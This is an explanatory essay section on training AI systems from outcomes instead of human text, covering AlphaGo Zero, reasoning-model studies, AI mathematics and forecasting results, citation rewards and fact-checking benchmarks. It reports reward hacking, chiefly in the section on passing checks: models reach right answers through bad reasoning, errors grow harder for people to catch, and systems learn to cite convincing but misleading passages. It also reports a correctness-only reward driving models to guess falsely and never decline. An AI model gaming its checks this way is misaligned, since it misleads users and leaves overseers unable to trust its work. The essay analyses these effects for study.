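*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared learning from people with learning from results. The program, AlphaGo Zero, began by playing Go at random against itself. At each move, it used its neural network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. Training adjusted the network to match the moves this search selected and to predict who would win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better moves for the network to learn from. The only outside signal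 was the winner of each game, which the rules determine.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Playing strength | Lost to the self-play version | Overtook the other within 24 hours of training |

The human-trained network was better than the self-play network at predicting human moves, but worse at playing Go. It isn't clear which better predicted the winners of professional games. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network did, but it has the larger error in their data table.

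After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often.

The same paper also describes AlphaGo Master, which is closer to the case of language models because it learned from human data first. Master used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so learning from people first didn't limit it to their level. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Because the two systems also used different features, we can't say how much of that gap came from the human games.

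Go is an unusually favorable case. The program could generate as many games as needed and use the rules to simulate what would happen next. Without this search, the larger network's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of the version that beat the European champion in 2015. A language model answering a question about dyslexia can't run a similar simulation to find out whether its answer is right.

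### New ability or better use of old ability

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used large-scale training on verifiable rewards to produce DeepSeek-R1, which correctly counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Many researchers believed that this kind of training let models discover new ways of reasoning, as AlphaGo Zero had discovered new moves. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models more attempts at each problem.

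A problem counted as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct. With one attempt, the trained models did better than the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every test. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the base version was about 9% ahead on one mathematics test at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the average score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

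The trained models could solve almost no problems that the base models couldn't. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did widen that range.

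Solving a problem once in many attempts is a generous standard. A model that is right 1% of the time will be right at least once in 256 independent attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

A user who asks this model once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. A majority vote probably won't help either, unless the other 99% of answers are so varied that no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. If training makes the model right nearly every time, its output becomes much more accurate, even if Yue and colleagues are correct that the model already had the ability. Their result challenges claims about what models can work out much more than claims about what models can learn to say reliably.

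The result may also depend on how developers train the model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model overtake its base version, and they suggested better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as possible improvements. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems. The GRPO formula suggests why the order could matter, because a model learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. Practice on easier problems could raise its success rate on the harder one above zero, and further training could then raise that rate more.

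### Mathematics

By 2026, models were producing answers to problems that no mathematician had solved. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that its model then formalized every argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

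A much larger release followed on October 6. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an internal model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization.

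The formally checked results are the strongest evidence so far that a model can correctly answer questions whose answers weren't in its training data. If a problem was open, no text in the training data contained the answer, and Lean checks the proof without relying on anyone's opinion. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal check also can't establish that a result is new or important. The novelty of OpenAI's earlier solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids, had already been disputed. Two mathematicians working on it alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

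The other manuscripts need expert readers, and errors turned up in the first days. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on, and it corrected fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He found seven noteworthy, and Lean had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

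It is hard to say how much of this success came from verifiable rewards. OpenAI has not released the model or its prompts, and the collection omits the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked for a list of those problems.

### Forecasting

Questions about the future become checkable when the future arrives. Suppose a model gives an event a probability *p*. A standard penalty, the Brier score, is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If events of this kind happen a share *q* of the time, the average penalty is

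*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and it is lowest when *p* = *q*. That looks like the result for the forum, except that *q* is now how often something happens rather than how often people say it. A forecaster trained this way has no reason to copy a belief that most people share, unless the belief is right.

*AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that the company LightningRod trained a model on 100,000 past forecasting questions. Mantic, a British startup, tests its system on historical data, grades the forecasts and uses the grades to improve it.

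The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems forecast the same events. An AI system won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and people took third and fourth. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that Mantic's system beat every human and every bot except one, laertes.

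Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, thinks his system gained by avoiding herd behavior. Human forecasters were overwhelmingly confident that one Shakira song would not overtake another on the Billboard chart, but it did, and Mantic's system had not bet heavily on the consensus. The system also gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance when the consensus was around 30%, so its Brier penalty was about 0.36, compared with about 0.49 for the consensus. These are the company's own examples of its successes, and a single election result isn't enough to tell which probability was better.

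Anyone can enter the Cup, and most people who do aren't very active. *AI forecasting in 2026* counts 1,130 human entrants in the spring tournament, of whom only 54 answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The result was closer when Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, matched ten professional forecasters from Metaculus against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten individually beat every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

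The best systems are now roughly level with the best people, but it isn't clear that training on outcomes is the reason. Most of the tournament bots are built around general-purpose language models, which larger companies keep improving for other reasons. The bots' developers add private data, combine models from several companies, and rerun old questions to see which instructions would have worked better. This last method also learns from outcomes, but it can change a system's instructions without changing the model's parameters.

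### Correct answers and false claims

Unlike a mathematics problem or a resolved forecast, a claim about dyslexia has no outcome to check. If training on checkable outcomes reduces common misconceptions, it must do so mostly by changing how models answer questions that nobody checked.

Some evidence suggests that training on outcomes that can be checked can make models less truthful. OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3, one of its reasoning models, made false claims at a higher rate than its predecessor. But reasoning models don't have to get worse in this respect. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini because it declined to answer more often.

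Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, show how the reward can cause this difference. They trained two small open models on factual questions with two versions of the reward. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the averages over four sets of questions when the models answered from memory:

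| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Rewarded only for correctness | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Declining scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Rewarded only for correctness | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Declining scored as 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

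Training for correctness alone made both Qwen and Llama more accurate but less truthful. When the models could consult retrieved documents, the same reward raised Qwen's rate of wrong answers from 46.5% to 50.1% but lowered Llama's from 54.1% to 47.7%.

The GRPO formula explains why the models stopped declining to answer. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a question, one "I don't know" and the other a false answer. Under the first reward, both get −1, so neither has an advantage. A correct guess scores higher than declining, so over many questions training favors guessing. Under the second reward, declining scores one point more than a false answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

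Changing the reward for declining moves this threshold. At −0.5, a model should answer if it is more than 25% sure, and at +0.5 only if it is more than 75% sure. Llama behaved accordingly on one of the tests with documents available:

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

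The models had trained on only one of the four question sets, so they had learned something more general about when to decline. Llama declined to answer 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer, while some of the other trained versions gave false answers to nearly all of them.

A small benefit also carried over to mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Transfer from mathematics to facts would matter more for myths. It could happen through better reasoning, which helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recover many facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helps only when the model has stored the fact and its reasoning doesn't lead back to the popular answer.

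Rewarding models for declining to answer has a similar limit because, like any confidence threshold, it doesn't stop a model from repeating a myth it is confident about. Adding the right answers to the training set would correct only the myths the developer already knew about.

### Passing the check without being right

A checker tests only part of what makes an answer good, but training rewards any answer that passes. For example, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing easy programming tests, the main effect was to make its mistakes harder for people to find.

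The problem can be worst on hard questions. Suppose a correct solution and a trick both pass the check, and the model at first produces the solution in 0.1% of its attempts and the trick in 1%. Both earn the same reward, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. After training, about 91% of the answers that pass will be tricks. On an easy question, where the model starts with the solution in 50% of its attempts and the trick in 1%, only 2% will be.

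In mathematics, the simplest way to exploit the check is to reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that their models rarely solved. The trained model had produced at least one valid argument for 23 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, but for only four of six from AIME, a much harder competition. A correct final answer therefore isn't proof of a correct argument. The samples are tiny and the base models had similar lapses, so these results don't show that training made the reasoning worse.

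Lucky guesses are more common when there are few options. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question will still pass about half the time. Passing by luck is much harder in Lean because it checks every step of a proof, but very few claims about the world can be written as theorems.

### Learning from experience

In his lecture *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, Sutton (2025) argues that AI is moving beyond learning only from human data. In the coming "era of experience", systems would learn from their own interactions and observations. The lecture draws on an essay he wrote with David Silver, whose work on AlphaGo Zero is the best argument for this view. Silver and colleagues suggested in 2017 that data from human experts may impose a ceiling on the systems that learn from it, and AlphaGo Zero beat every version of AlphaGo that had used such data.

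Yue and colleagues partly agree. They think current training falls short of this ideal because models mostly answer isolated questions, and they suggest that longer interaction with an environment could give models experience that no human text contains.

A stronger objection is that many outcomes depend on what people believe. Suppose a model learns to predict which children will later be diagnosed with dyslexia. If the people who diagnose them think reversing letters is a sign of dyslexia, they will diagnose children who reverse letters more often. Training will then reward the model for learning this myth, even though every diagnosis it trained on really happened. Scores on a reading test would be a better signal, but someone has to know enough to choose them.

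Outcomes like these also arrive slowly. AlphaGo Zero got the results of 4.9 million games in three days, while researchers may need years to follow a few hundred children until they can read. For most questions of this kind, looking up existing studies would be much quicker for a model.

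## Evidence from documents, tools and measurements

A model with a search tool can find a study of dyslexia and answer from it, even if the study never appeared in its training text. If people also give the model measurements, the limit from information theory becomes

*I*(world; answer) ≤ *I*(world; training text, retrieved documents, measurements)

so each new document or measurement can raise the limit.

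Suppose a model has to find out whether children with dyslexia reverse letters more often than other children. It finds a table in which 40 of 100 children with dyslexia and 38 of 100 other children reversed letters. A short program can calculate that the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about seven points, so the table gives little reason to believe in a real difference. Calculation doesn't appear in the formula because it adds no information about children. The program only works out what the table implies, but without the kind of mistake GPT-3 made with 1241 × 123. If nobody had tested any children, neither searching nor calculating would help, and someone would have to test some.

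Retrieved documents can be newer than the training text, and a model can choose a research review over a forum post. But people wrote most of these documents, so they can still contain errors that experts share.

### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then wrote an answer that cited those passages.

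Nakano and colleagues first trained a language model to answer questions using a web browser by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser. They then trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers wouldn't have expected imitation alone to pass 50%, except perhaps by making fewer random mistakes than the demonstrators.

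Raters also preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. This result is weaker because many of the Reddit questions had only a few low-effort answers.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were better than GPT-3's but well below the 94% and 87% scored by the student who took the test. WebGPT's answer to a question about what happens if you smash a mirror was that you might cut yourself. But some of its answers included quotes from highly unreliable websites, and its answer to another question was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

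The citations made rating easier, because raters could check whether a passage supported a claim instead of researching the claim. Nakano and colleagues warned that this also rewards a model for picking passages that raters will find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The model also usually accepted the assumptions in a question. For example, someone who asked it why dyslexic children see letters backwards might have received a well-cited explanation, even though the belief that they do is a myth.

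### Training a model to search and cite

Newer systems get most of their reward from automatic checks. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained models on questions that require several searches. A simple example would be "What is the capital of the country where the architect of the Louvre's glass pyramid was born?" Before training, a language model splits each question into statements with blanks: A designed the pyramid, A was born in B, and the capital of B is C. Each attempt then goes as follows:

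1. The model searches the web, opens pages and looks for keywords in them until it is ready to answer.
2. It writes an explanation with citations, followed by a final answer.
3. Another language model, the judge, compares the final answer with the known one. The outcome *R* is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. The judge checks whether the explanation fills in the blanks, and whether the cited pages support each completed statement.
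5. A program removes any supported statement that doesn't connect to the final answer. The share of statements that remain is the citation score, *s*.

The reward is

0.7*R* + 0.3*R* × *s*/*s*ₘₐₓ

where *s*ₘₐₓ is the best citation score among the attempts at that question. An attempt that guesses "Beijing" without citing anything earns 0.7. One that also identifies I. M. Pei and China, with good citations, earns up to 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the model supports it.

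Training uses a version of GRPO. When every attempt at a question is right, the model learns nothing from a reward for correctness alone, but the reward used here still gives higher scores to attempts with better evidence.

The researchers tested a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online:

| Training | Score with 64,000 tokens of working space | Score with 128,000 tokens | Statements supported and connected, out of 10.1 |
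|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 20.5% | 4.5 |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 16.0% | 18.9% | 4.0 |
| Rewarded for citations as well | 17.9% | 24.8% | 5.2 |

The last column covers only questions that all three versions answered correctly. Training on correctness alone helped at 64,000 tokens, the length used in training, but made the model slightly worse at longer lengths. The model had learned to settle on an answer that fit the last few clues without checking the rest. Rewarding citations on wrong answers lowered a smaller model's score from 17.5% to 13.3%.

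This method needs questions with short, known answers. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long reports instead. A language model drew up grading criteria from search results and revised them as training went on. A smaller part of the reward came from citations. For each claim with a citation, a judge gave *r* a value of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and set *p* to 1 if the cited text was relevant and 0 if it wasn't. The claim's score was

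2*rp*/(*r* + *p*)

or zero if both were zero. A relevant passage that supports only part of a claim therefore scores 0.67.

Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Shao and colleagues' model on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Removing the citation reward made little difference, so the grading criteria probably produced most of the gain. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, the model with search tools answered 70.5% correctly before the researchers trained it and 75.9% after all their training. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the full set correctly from memory, so for short factual questions, access to search can matter more than training a model to use it well.

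The citation formula doesn't measure whether the source is right. If a web page says reversed letters are a sign of dyslexia, it fully supports that claim, and a model that cites it gets full marks even if the claim is false.

### Automated fact-checkers and human ones

Checking a statement against a page is fairly easy for a language model. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 164 of their judge's citation decisions by hand and agreed with 95.1%. Deciding whether a statement is true is harder, and people often disagree about it too.

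*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five language models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. The accuracy figure must cover only the claims it ruled on, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. On that reading, GPT-4o was right on about 42% of all the claims and wrong on 15%. Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely declined, was right on about 57% and wrong on 32%. GPT-4o was more truthful because it gave fewer wrong verdicts, even though Llama gave more correct ones.

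Users of the social network X often ask its chatbot, Grok, to check posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 57.9% of 188 posts. It then compares Grok with another AI system, Perplexity, on different posts. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, Perplexity confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The professionals also had an "uncertain" category, which gave them more ways to disagree with Grok. But the two AI systems could also have agreed more often partly because they make some of the same mistakes.

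Human verdicts are an imperfect standard as well. In *NewsBench* (2026), expert evaluators of AI-written news agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard rather than the facts. An AI judge also agreed moderately with the experts' final labels. A fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that in 60% of them the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one article had stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some were still in force.

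An AI checker can therefore catch errors that experts miss, but this doesn't show that it is superhuman. The 60% includes ambiguous claims as well as clear errors, and the review didn't cover false claims that the experts caught and the AI accepted. To show that an AI is better than human checkers, researchers would have to use the evidence to settle both the cases where only the AI rejected a claim and the cases where only the humans did. They would also have to say whether the human checkers were professionals with enough time or hurried crowdworkers.

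### How often citations hold up

A model can cite a page that doesn't exist, or a real page that doesn't support its claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists earlier measurements of how often citations support their claims. On a 2025 set of 100 research tasks, the rate ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark built from questions people had asked Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The two benchmarks used different tasks and scoring, so the lower scores aren't evidence of a decline.

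Searching more doesn't necessarily make a model's reports more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated reports by 14 models and found that the links in them usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was much weaker. When models searched more deeply, their accuracy fell while their links looked as good as before.

Models also add unsupported claims when they are given the right document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did this at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so newer models aren't always more faithful to their sources.

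### When documents and memory disagree

A search can return the same popular error many times. If a search engine picked ten posts at random from the forum, seven or eight would repeat the dyslexia myth. Real search engines favor some websites over others, which helps only if the favored sites are more accurate. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading documents can lead AI research systems to false conclusions.

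Models often have to choose between conflicting sources. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions lead to contradictory evidence, even when the question itself is unambiguous. It also cites evidence that models often ignore such conflicts and answer too confidently.

A document can contradict the model's memory, too. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions of some kind, the model's memory is right with probability *m* and a web page is right with probability *d*, independently. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the page is

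*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *d*)]

Suppose a document and a measurement disagree on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If the document is 80% reliable, the probability that it is right is 31% when the measurement is 90% reliable and 73% when the measurement is 60% reliable. The model should follow the more reliable source, which requires estimating how reliable each one is.

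Whether a model relies on its memory or on the text it is given seems to depend heavily on how much text it sees and how well written that text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models kept to their memory 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped one name for another in a passage, but followed a fluent contradicting passage 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, they fell back on memory less than 3.6% of the time. In another of these studies, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 89.2% of questions about things it knew, but only 33.7% when it also saw highly plausible text that conflicted with its knowledge. A well-written page could therefore make a model repeat a myth that it would have rejected from memory.

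Some systems instead rely too much on what the model remembers. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) tested 1,000 questions with documents chosen to contradict the model's memory. A basic retrieval system hallucinated on 72.1% of them, and the paper's own method, which estimates how much the evidence conflicts, reduced this to 38.5%. The paper treats overreliance on memory as the fault to correct, but keeping to memory would be the better choice if the document were wrong.

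*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave models two conflicting sources in different languages. The models picked the correct source most often when they could already answer the question in both languages. They were easiest to mislead when they could not reliably answer it in either, which is also when models most need to look things up.

### Experiments and outside critics

New measurements can reveal facts that no document contains. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery made in existing DNA data. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 Claude agents searched a DNA sequence database for 21 hours and picked 20 of more than 200,000 genes for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that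 infect bacteria. Human scientists did the laboratory work. Nobody knows yet what the enzyme system does, and other scientists haven't reviewed the results.

Claude may not have been the first to make this discovery. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an expert at the University of Copenhagen said that the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that the team had worked on the system for four years without publishing. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' input and that its biologists have no access to such records. If Anthropic is right, Claude found something that a few people already knew but that no published text described.

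*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced A-Lab, a robotic facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes powders computers have predicted should exist. Software chooses a recipe, and robots carry it out. A program then identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays, and the system uses the result to improve the next recipe. According to Chemistry World, the team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

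Outside chemists Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed materials were probably known compounds. The predictions assumed that the different atoms sit in a regular order, but in the known compounds some of them are mixed at random over the same positions. The ordered and disordered versions can scatter X-rays in similar ways.

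*Author Correction* (2026), by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later addressed the concerns about identification and novelty. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the correction upheld 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. That gives a success rate of 63% (36 of 57 targets), compared with the 71% originally claimed. The correction also narrowed "new" to mean new to the platform that made the predictions, so other chemists may have made some of the compounds before.

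The A-Lab team and its critics still seem to disagree about what many of the powders were, even though the X-ray measurements came from instruments rather than human opinion. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming such results with a second, independent kind of measurement. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab is installing a furnace that will track reactions as they happen. At present, researchers know only what went into the furnace and what came out.
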